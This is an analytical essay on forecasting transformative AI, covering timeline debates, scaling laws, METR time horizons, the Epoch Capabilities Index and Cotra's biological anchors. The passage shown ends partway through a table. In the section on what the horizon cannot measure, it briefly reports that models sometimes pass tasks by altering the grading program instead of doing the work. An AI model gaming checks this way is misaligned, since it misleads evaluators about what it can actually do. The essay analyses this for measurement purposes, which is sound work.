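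A final reply is that AI could transform the world without this ability. Cotra made this case in *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from November 2023 moderated by Oliver Habryka. She agreed that language models were much worse than people at learning things far from their training, and leaned towards thinking they would still be worse in ten years. But she argued that an AI engineer could rely on instincts from training, much as a grizzly bear relies on evolved instincts to catch salmon. Developers could also compensate for poor learning with a model's vast knowledge and with written notes that it looks up later. Cotra expected this approach to leave awkward gaps that would take time to work around, which is one reason her forecast was later than Kokotajlo's.

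### Why should everything the laboratories try fail?

The same dialogue contains one of the clearest arguments about an obstacle that nobody can name. Its participants estimated how many years it would take for AI to be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Their median estimates were 4 years for Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Ege Erdil of Epoch AI.

Erdil gave a 50% chance that models based on compute captured all or most of what mattered. He said that if he had been sure of them, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra. His forecast was longer because he gave the other 50% to worlds in which these models had left out something important, and he saw no clear path to AGI in those worlds. He added that "any specific thing we can name is unlikely to be what we're missing".

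Kokotajlo asked what would go wrong if a laboratory tried to use the AI systems of 2030 as engineers. Erdil replied that they might lose track during long chains of thought, fail to debug complicated code, or have poor intuitions about which research to pursue. Kokotajlo thought these weaknesses would shrink within a few years and not slow progress much in the meantime. He asked why, if the remaining work was ordinary engineering, it should take another 30 years after 2030 instead of 3 or 300. Erdil said he was mostly giving the betting odds he would accept. He put the chance of a wait longer than 75 years at one in three, and of one longer than 175 years at one in five. He found it hard to believe that the problem would remain unsolved after 300 years of better hardware and software.

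In the comments, Kokotajlo pressed further, asking for a theory of why everything the laboratories would try before 2030 should fail. He attributed the weaknesses to developers not yet having trained models to keep up a long train of thought or to debug complex code. Basic language models had also been poor chatbots until developers trained them to chat.

Another commenter thought the laboratories would not succeed by 2027, but did not claim that they would still be failing in 2030. The commenter argued that language models had improved quickly because developers had an enormous supply of text. There was no similar supply of week-long chains of thought or difficult debugging sessions, so laboratories would have to find, refine and scale new techniques. Kokotajlo agreed that people who imagine a series of steps usually underestimate how long the steps will take, but said he had already allowed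 for this. He could picture AGI arriving in 2025 and had roughly doubled the wait to get his median of 2027. He would not add another ten years, because his forecasts beyond the first few years were based on trends, not imagined steps.

Later events support Kokotajlo on training data. Reasoning models learn from their own successful attempts, so developers did not need people to write millions of long chains of thought. Progress was also faster than in Erdil's median scenario. He had suggested that AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, but AI systems reached that standard in less than two. He had imagined individual laboratories earning about $30 billion a year after ten years, but the leading company's annualised revenue was already about $20 billion after two.

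Erdil's list has held up better, since research taste and complicated software were still weak points for OpenAI's agents in November 2026. In early 2025 he shortened his median from 40 years to 30, mainly because of revenue. He said progress on coherence and agency had only continued its earlier trend. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports a similar estimate from him of at least 30 to 35 years before AI greatly speeds up economic growth. According to the summary, he sees models' odd failures at common-sense planning as signs of deep gaps in agency.

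Kokotajlo's question is fair to ask anyone who names an obstacle, because people can propose specific remedies for it. It is less fair to ask someone who expects an unknown obstacle, because they can't describe it. They should still become less confident in that expectation each time known obstacles are overcome sooner than expected. Erdil did this when he shortened his median timeline by ten years, though others might have made a larger change.

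### How long does a new paradigm take?

Even if AGI needs a new paradigm, it may not be far away. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued this in May 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The Transformer was then nine years old, so he expected an equally important successor in about nine more years, with a 25% chance of one within three.

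He gives the numbers without a formula, but they follow from a simple one. Suppose that a paradigm has lasted a years and that today is equally likely to fall at any point in its total lifetime. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The paradigm will last more than t further years only if that fraction is below a/(a + t), so

P(no successor within t years) = a / (a + t)

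Setting this to one half gives t = a, the median wait. Setting it to three quarters gives t = a/3, and there is a 25% chance that the wait is no longer than this. For the Transformer, these waits are nine years and three years. Skeptics can also cite the formula, because its long tail leaves a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81.

The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander lists several landmarks on the way to current models, and the table gives the formula's result for each as of 2026.

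| Last comparable advance | Age in years | Chance of a successor within 3 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 60% | 2 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 43% | 4 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network with several layers (1967) | 59 | 5% | 59 years |

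To choose a row, a forecaster has to know how different AGI will be from today's models, and the critics disagree about that. Alexander uses both the Transformer and deep learning, and for deep learning he puts the 25% point at about five years. LeCun would keep deep learning but drop language models, so the Transformer's row fits his view. Benson-Tilsen could reasonably argue for an older ancestor.

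Erdil's odds closely fit the same formula. With a set to 40, the formula gives a 35% chance of waiting more than 75 years and a 19% chance of waiting more than 175, while Erdil gives one in three and one in five. He did not derive his odds this way, and he was forecasting the automation of remote work, not the next paradigm. But a forecaster who shares Alexander's reasoning about the shape of the uncertainty could still reach Erdil's dates by thinking that the last comparable advance happened 40 years ago.

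Each row also relies on a single, unfinished case. Someone who applied the formula in 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, would have expected a successor by about 1985, but the next landmark on Alexander's list came in 2010. The formula gave a 21% chance of a wait that long, so the delay doesn't refute it, but five or six landmarks are too few to show that it works. People also choose landmarks with hindsight, and few would have counted the Transformer as one in 2017.

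Alexander thinks the real wait will be shorter than the formula suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. More researchers should help only if they look for alternatives, and he also says that leading laboratories won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while language models keep improving. But investors and at least one leading laboratory are already backing alternatives, which supports his view more than that remark implies. Transformer reports that LeCun's AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, which the former DeepMind researcher David Silver founded, each raised over $1 billion. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who helped to invent the Transformer, to study new designs.

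A larger problem is that the formula gives the chance of some advance as important as the Transformer, and AGI may still need another advance after that. A comment in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes a more relevant estimate from Kokotajlo, "maybe like 8%/yr" for a breakthrough, such as learning while in use, that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two. This is between the formula's first-year figures for the Transformer (10%) and deep learning (6%).

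If one idea is missing and has an 8% chance of being found each year, the chance of finding it within ten years is 57%. If five ideas are missing, each with the same yearly chance, and researchers can look for them all at once, the chance of finding all five within ten years is about 6%. If researchers must find each idea before they can start on the next, the chance is well under 1%. The number five is invented, but the example shows why Alexander's argument is a much better answer to Byrnes than to Benson-Tilsen. Uncertainty about how many ideas are missing can matter more than the rate at which they are found.

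### How fast could a laboratory scale it up?

A new idea also has to become a useful system. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, and Alexander attributes most of that time to scaling up. Laboratories now own the computers needed to scale up, so he thinks they could quickly train a very large model with any new method they were willing to commit to.

Reasoning models are a good example of this, because developers could add the method to models they already had. World models are a harder test. Transformer quotes Oliver Cameron, head of the world-model company Odyssey, who in 2026 called current general-purpose world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". To improve as much as language models did after GPT-2, world models would need far more data, ideally first-person video of people doing ordinary tasks. The internet has much less of this than text, and companies are paying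 people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with head-mounted cameras.

OpenAI took 16 months to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and just over four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If world models improved on the same schedule from the middle of 2026, they would reach the equivalent of GPT-4 in the middle of 2030, though plentiful computing power or a shortage of video might move that date earlier or later, respectively. So a method that needs a new kind of data could still take years to mature, even though Alexander is right that laboratories have removed one cause of delay.

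Byrnes expects much less delay than Alexander does. He guesses that the algorithm he thinks is missing could train a human-level AI on about one gaming graphics card, and that getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of work. In that case, nobody would see the path until it was nearly over. But his timeline seems too short even if the idea is simple. A short guide can explain the central idea of a language model, yet engineers have spent many years making language models efficient and reliable.

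Alexander also expects that if scaling stops working, there will be "a few months of confusion" while laboratories try out the proposals they "already have lying around", and then progress will continue from where it stopped. This supports the view only if the necessary idea has already been written down, which is the point in dispute. If Benson-Tilsen or Byrnes is right, none of the existing proposals will work, and the confusion could last much longer.

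### Continual learning as a test case

Laboratories, critics and forecasters all list continual learning among the abilities AI still lacks, so it is a good test of whether a missing ability requires a new idea. Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training, so the model keeps nothing new from a conversation unless another program saves a note.

The obvious remedy is to go on training. In its simplest form, each training step changes the weights w in the direction that reduces the error on the new material:

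new w = w − η × ∇L_new(w)

Here L_new is the error on that material, ∇L_new is its slope with respect to each weight, and η sets the size of the step. This rule does not protect what the model learned earlier. The same weights store many skills, so a change that improves one can ruin another. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, now known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

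Researchers have several ways to reduce it. They can mix old examples with the new ones, which is the replay that Hassabis hopes to adapt from the brain. They can also penalise changes to important weights, as James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind did in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017):

L = L_new + (λ/2) × Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

In this formula, w_i* is the value of a weight after the earlier training, F_i estimates how much the earlier tasks depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps important weights close to their old values and lets unimportant ones change freely. The method worked on sets of small tasks, including Atari games. It becomes harder to apply when a model has hundreds of billions of weights and nobody can list everything it has learned.

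In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues, in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, found a way for a language model to forget less when it learns new facts. They gave the model a large bank of memory slots and updated only those that the new facts used unusually heavily. Its score on questions it could answer before fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training and 71% with a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. The model with memory slots learned the new facts equally well.

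In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model read a passage, write its own study notes and then train on them. After it had learned to write more useful notes, it answered 47% of questions about the passages correctly without seeing the passages again, compared with about 33% when it trained on the passages alone. But it tended to forget earlier passages as it trained on more.

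These results suggest that researchers have some idea how to do continual learning, but they fall well short of what an employee does. Both experiments mainly taught facts from short texts to models much smaller than the leading ones, whereas an employee picks up skills and judgement over months and rarely loses basic skills in the process. Byrnes has also argued that a model can't acquire this ability by imitating people who have it. He suspects that no change to the later stages of training would supply it either, but he has not made a case for that. One reply is that continual learning depends on the design of the system, so a laboratory could build it in without the model having to learn it by imitation.

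The evidence from 2026 is mostly about products, and in October the leading ones still lacked continual learning. In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo sketched a scenario in which, by the third quarter of 2025, a model was already learning continually from its work for customers and gaining skills without levelling off. He later said that this was a thought experiment and slightly faster than his median forecast. The participants gave their probability of AGI by 2027 at each stage of the scenario. At this stage, Kokotajlo's would have risen from 70% to 90%, Cotra's from 50% to 75%, and Erdil's from 15% to 30%.

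Continual learning may be missing from products because laboratories don't know how to make it work at scale, or because they haven't needed it badly enough. They replace their models every few months, and each new model brings fresh knowledge. A model that learned separately for every customer would be expensive to run and hard to check for safety, and each customer would have to start again when the next model came out. As long as frequent replacement works, this absence is only weak evidence that an idea is missing. The evidence would be much stronger if replacement stopped bringing large gains and models still forgot what they had learned after laboratories put their full computing power behind the published methods.

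## How far do measured trends predict the next systems?

A forecaster who can't tell whether AI needs a new idea can still measure how fast current methods are improving and extrapolate. Researchers have fitted trends to models' error in predicting text, the length of the tasks they can finish, and their combined scores on many tests. The trends in prediction error are the most exact but the hardest to translate into anything a user would notice.

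### Error on text

In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which made these curves widely known. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind separated the effects of size and data in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their formula is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's average prediction error on text, N is its number of weights, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and endless data, because nobody can predict the next word perfectly. A and B set how much error comes from limited model size and limited data, and the exponents α and β set how quickly that error shrinks as N and D grow. From over 400 training runs, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

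Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade size against data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its successor, Chinchilla, used about the same compute but had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula correctly predicts that Chinchilla would do better, with an error of 1.94 (0.16 of it from too little data) against Gopher's 1.99 (0.25 from too little data). Chinchilla also scored about 67.5% on a large set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60%, but the formula can't be used to predict that a difference of less than 0.06 in error would correspond to a gain of seven or eight points on an exam.

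According to OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), the company used such formulas to predict the model's final error accurately from training runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems, from runs with at most a thousandth of the compute. Other skills changed less regularly with scale. When earlier models had to judge whether a bet was wise given what the gambler knew at the time, larger ones did worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

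Skills can also seem to appear suddenly because of how people score them. If a correct answer needs ten correct tokens in a row, and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

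*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many abrupt gains in model performance. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) showed that many of these gains become smooth curves if a model gets partial credit. This helps forecasters who can measure partial progress. But a user who needs the whole answer will still see the skill arrive quickly, and for most valuable work nobody knows how many steps a model must get right.

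Later attempts to predict skills have had mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published data and found that performance on a task scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could change the pattern completely. Pimpale and colleagues had more success in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). They first predicted a model's general ability and then its score on a particular test. They forecast that the best agents would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast was somewhat too high, but it was about as good as the median forecaster's in the survey that AI Digest ran and Epoch AI reviewed.

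The formula for L covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the improvement in reasoning models came from later training on tasks with checkable answers. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the next model's error on text precisely without predicting that improvement.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring finished tasks directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began with 170 tasks in software and machine-learning research. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files was a shell script, took a person a few seconds. One eight-hour task was to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

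They then timed skilled people, who had about five years' experience on average, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times that successful people took. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked the results. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

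Here t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because P is one half when t equals h. How long the model takes doesn't matter.

For example, a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 should succeed at 86% of 15-minute tasks, 80% of 24-minute tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success is a fifth of its horizon at 50%, which is typical of the models that Kwa and colleagues tested.

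The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The horizon doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240) between GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 in 2025, which had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's horizon because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's result together. If every horizon were ten times too long, each future milestone would arrive 3.3 doublings later, or a little under two years.

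In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The long-run trend barely changed, but the recent trend became faster.

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The 196.5-day figure combines results from the two sets of tasks, because METR did not retest the models from before 2023. Switching to the new tasks lowered the measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line between them steeper. The models had not changed, so the recent doubling time depends partly on which tasks METR chose.

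In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It warned that results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as fewer of its tasks were too hard for the models. In November METR added much longer tasks and published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

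### From two days' work to a month's

To see how much the choice of trend matters, take a model with a horizon of 16 hours, about two days' work. A working month is 167 hours, and the number of doublings between them is

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

| Doubling time | Wait for a horizon of one working month |
|---|---|
| 89 days | 0.8 years |
| 3.6 months | 1.0 years |
| 4 months | 1.1 years |
| 7 months | 2.0 years |

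All four doubling times come from serious analyses of largely the same data. At the slowest rate, a tenfold increase takes over a year longer than at the fastest, and the gap widens with each further increase.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that Cotra made in January 2026, when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra knew that progress might have sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, Opus 4.6 already had a measured horizon of about 12 hours.

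If a working week means 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra reached roughly her 80th percentile months early. The horizon rose about eightfold from Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 to Astra in September 2026. That is three doublings in a little over nine months, close to the 89-day trend, whereas the seven-month trend would have given only about 13 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but a forecaster who used only the newest data would have done better in 2026 than one who used the whole record.

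In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and expected a horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At a doubling every 3.6 months, a model line that reached 40 hours in September 2026 would reach one working month in spring 2027, more than a year before the early end of that range. Such ranges can mislead by leaving out some of the uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's line as far as a working year, explains that its own range reflects differences between the models in the fit but not uncertainty about METR's tasks. It presents its dates as what would follow if the trend continued, not as forecasts.

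### What the horizon can't measure well

Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to test on people. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the human times in the whole set are expert estimates, not measurements. The shortage of long tasks matters most for the newest models, which fail few of the tasks in the set. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* called values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks METR had before November.

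A model may also pass a task without doing the work, for instance by altering the program that marks it. METR removed or rewrote some tasks that made this too easy, but evaluators still have to decide how to score the cheating they find. Suppose a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails the other three. With the same β as before, its horizon is about 5 hours if the evaluators count the cheating as failure, 11 hours if they discard those attempts, and 21 hours if they count them as successes. The highest figure is about two doublings above the lowest, which is equivalent to half a year or more of progress.

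The standard of 50% success is also low. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus says that Anthropic's Mythos had exhausted METR's tasks only at that standard and would still fail plenty of them at 80% or 95%. In METR's first paper, the doubling time was 204 days at 80% success and 207 days at 50%, so requiring higher reliability delays each milestone but leaves the pace about the same. If the tasks a system can complete at 80% are a fifth as long as those it can complete at 50%, the delay is 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months on the old trend and eight on the recent one.

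Nobody knows how long the delay is for near-perfect reliability. Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence, and extending the fitted curve to that level means assuming its shape is right. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, describes the logistic curve as a convenient form, not an explanation of how reasoning fails. It also tries a curve on which success decays exponentially with task length. The two curves ranked models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar size. But for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the logistic curve in the example above puts the 95% horizon at about half an hour, and exponential decay puts it at about 70 minutes.

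### Tests and real work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a program scores every task, that none involves working with other agents, and that mistakes rarely have consequences. He also thinks the people METR timed were too few and too unrepresentative, and concludes that the results show almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

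Kwa and colleagues had tested some of this. They scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves. That is decent evidence against Witkin's strongest conclusion, though even the messier tasks were marked automatically.

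On a small set of real problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' results fitted the contractors' times, so a ten-hour horizon may correspond to only an hour or two of work for someone who knows the project well.

This helps to explain why records from inside the laboratories show shorter horizons than benchmarks do. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If experts on a project work ten times faster than METR's testers, a three- to fourfold gap would remain, or about two doublings. At the recent pace, a fixed gap of that size would delay useful systems by less than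 a year.

Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, and the success rate used to measure progress matters here. OpenAI reports that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better in October on the longer tasks than in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. Progress may still have been slow on work that people can leave unchecked. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed what they hand over as the agents improved, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), so neither trend compares identical tasks.

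The time horizon fits work that depends on judgement least well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers found useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend measured on tasks that a program can mark could therefore continue for years without showing when models will be able to choose a good research direction.

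### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. It uses item-response theory, a method that psychologists developed to score people who have taken different exams. In a simple form, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b × (C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b sets how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer estimates all of these numbers together from the published results. Epoch AI can add a harder benchmark when an old one stops being informative, as long as some models have taken both.

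Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index isn't tied to anything outside the tests, such as the time a task takes a person. That lets it cover many subjects but makes it hard to interpret. Epoch AI chose the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and a gain of ten points has no direct meaning for an employer.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year. A later estimate, from the end of 2024 onwards, is 14 points a year, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the same Russian report.

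Naam's rule of thumb is that, among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. Eight points a year would then mean a doubling every seven and a half months, and 14 or 15 points a year would mean one about every four months. These rates are close to METR's long-run and recent trends, respectively. The agreement makes it less likely that the acceleration is an accident of METR's particular tasks, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because both measures cover many of the same models and rely on tasks that are easy to mark.

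The index has also been predictable from one model to the next. When METR's result for Mythos caused alarm in May 2026, Marcus replied that the model was not far off the ECI trend. A forecaster who had extended that trend could have predicted Mythos's score fairly well but would have known much less about how useful the model would be. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The two models in the paper's title had the highest ECI scores.

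### Could anyone have foreseen the change in 2024?

GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index in March 2023. At the old trend of eight points a year, scores would have reached about 153 by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. By Naam's rule, that 14-point gap corresponds to nearly three doublings of the horizon, so the old trend would have underestimated the horizon by a factor of about seven.

No one could have predicted this acceleration from the earlier scores alone. A steady trend doesn't show when its slope will change or in which direction. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, whose main ideas had already been published. A careful reader of those papers might therefore have expected faster progress, as a few did, but the papers gave little basis for predicting that the rate would nearly double.

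Part of the acceleration in METR's data may come from its tasks. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and let the data determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a modest gain in ability in this range raises a model's horizon sharply. The leading models passed through this range in 2024. GPT-4o's horizon was about 5 minutes, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 40 minutes for o1 in December.

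This can't be the whole explanation, because rapid growth continued afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's newer tasks, and Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Even after the correction of March 2026, the horizon doubled roughly every four months, and all of that growth was above the flat region. The long-run trend probably understates the rate of growth in those two years, while the 89-day figure may slightly overstate it.

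People took a long time to become confident about the change. Over six months, a slope of 15 points a year adds only 3.5 points more than a slope of eight, a difference that one unusually good or bad model could hide. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues noticed that o3 was well above their trend line and wrote that the trend might have accelerated. In April 2026, two years after Epoch AI's date for the change, Lee could still reasonably write that the latest acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

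The faster pace could also end without warning. Laboratories could quickly expand the training behind reasoning models while it was a small part of their budgets. If this training takes 1% of a laboratory's training compute, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, it can't grow much faster than the total. Measurements up to November 2026 show no slowdown, but a forecaster has to decide whether to expect one. From 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would grow to more than three working years by the end of 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, but only to about three and a half working months if the doubling time returned to seven months.

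## How much computing power would transformative AI need?

A trend in test scores shows how fast AI is improving, but not how much more it must improve before it could transform the world. Some forecasters measure this by estimating a compute requirement, the amount of computation needed to train transformative AI. They then work out when a developer could supply that much.

The oldest version of this method uses only the brain's speed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces it to Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who estimated how many operations the brain performs each second and when computers would match it. Moravec's 1988 estimate was 2010, which he revised to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both estimated the late 2020s. But a computer as fast as a brain still needs a program, and in modern AI the program comes from training, which takes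 far more computation than running the finished system for a second.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) therefore estimated how much computing power it would take to train a single model whose copies would together change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She assumed that developers would use 2020 methods and have two to five years to work out the details. Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, called the report a draft.

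### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's preferred estimates multiply three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model needs to take in as much information as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. The last term is the number of such stretches of experience that training requires. It grows with P, the number of weights, because larger models need more data.

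Cotra bases F on the brain, which has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, each firing between once every ten seconds and twice a second. Her central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second. She raised this to 10^16 for the model because a brief comparison by the researcher Paul Christiano had found that machines typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. In an earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander pointed out that the adjustment could go either way. Human designers might do better than evolution, or they might do worse, since they still can't match much of biology.

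Cotra then derived P from F. Neural networks usually perform 1 to 100 FLOP per weight each time they process an input, and she expected the model to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per subjective second, based on how fast people speak, read and react. These ranges give 10^13 to 10^17 weights. She settled on about 3 × 10^14, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

For the amount of data, one of her worked examples uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With 3 × 10^14 weights, the model would need

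1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14

stretches of experience. If each lasts 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, the total is

10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

Cotra combined probability distributions for all these quantities instead of multiplying single values, and her median was somewhat lower, at about 3 × 10^34. This is more than a billion times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4.

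In Cotra's formula, an error in the estimate of the brain's speed produces a larger error in the requirement. If F is ten times higher, so is P, which raises the data by a factor of 10^0.8, or about six, and the requirement by a factor of about 63. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of the brain's speed is at least five orders of magnitude above Cotra's, which would raise the requirement by at least nine orders of magnitude.

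### How long before feedback arrives?

Cotra considered H her largest source of uncertainty and thought it could plausibly be anywhere from one second to several years. A model that learns to predict text gets feedback after every word. One that handles customer calls might need a few minutes of conversation before anyone can tell whether it did well, though probably less, because most replies can be judged immediately.

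Cotra worried that transformative AI would have to train with much longer waits for feedback because it would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and was still of little use in most jobs. Cotra guessed that animals had become good at learning through natural selection over many generations. A generation lasts months or years, so training an AI to have the same ability might require waiting about that long for feedback.

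She also listed ways to shorten the wait for feedback. Adults can praise a child for brushing its teeth long before the benefits appear, and people can reward a model's promising steps in the same way. Developers might break a long decision into short pieces of reasoning. Some short-range skills may also carry over to longer tasks. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota played very well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

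The computing power required depends heavily on the balance between short and long skills. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a model spends a fraction q of its training on the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder on the next shortest, and so on up to skills that take 32 years. Lowering q from 80% to 20% raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, and the computing power required by a factor of about 150,000.

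### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra split the range of horizons into three parts and treated each as a separate hypothesis. She added three more, based on the genome, a human lifetime and the whole of evolution. The table gives her medians. The weights come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, in which some medians differ from hers by up to a factor of ten.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
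|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a person's growth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^31 | 15% |
| Genome | As many weights as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
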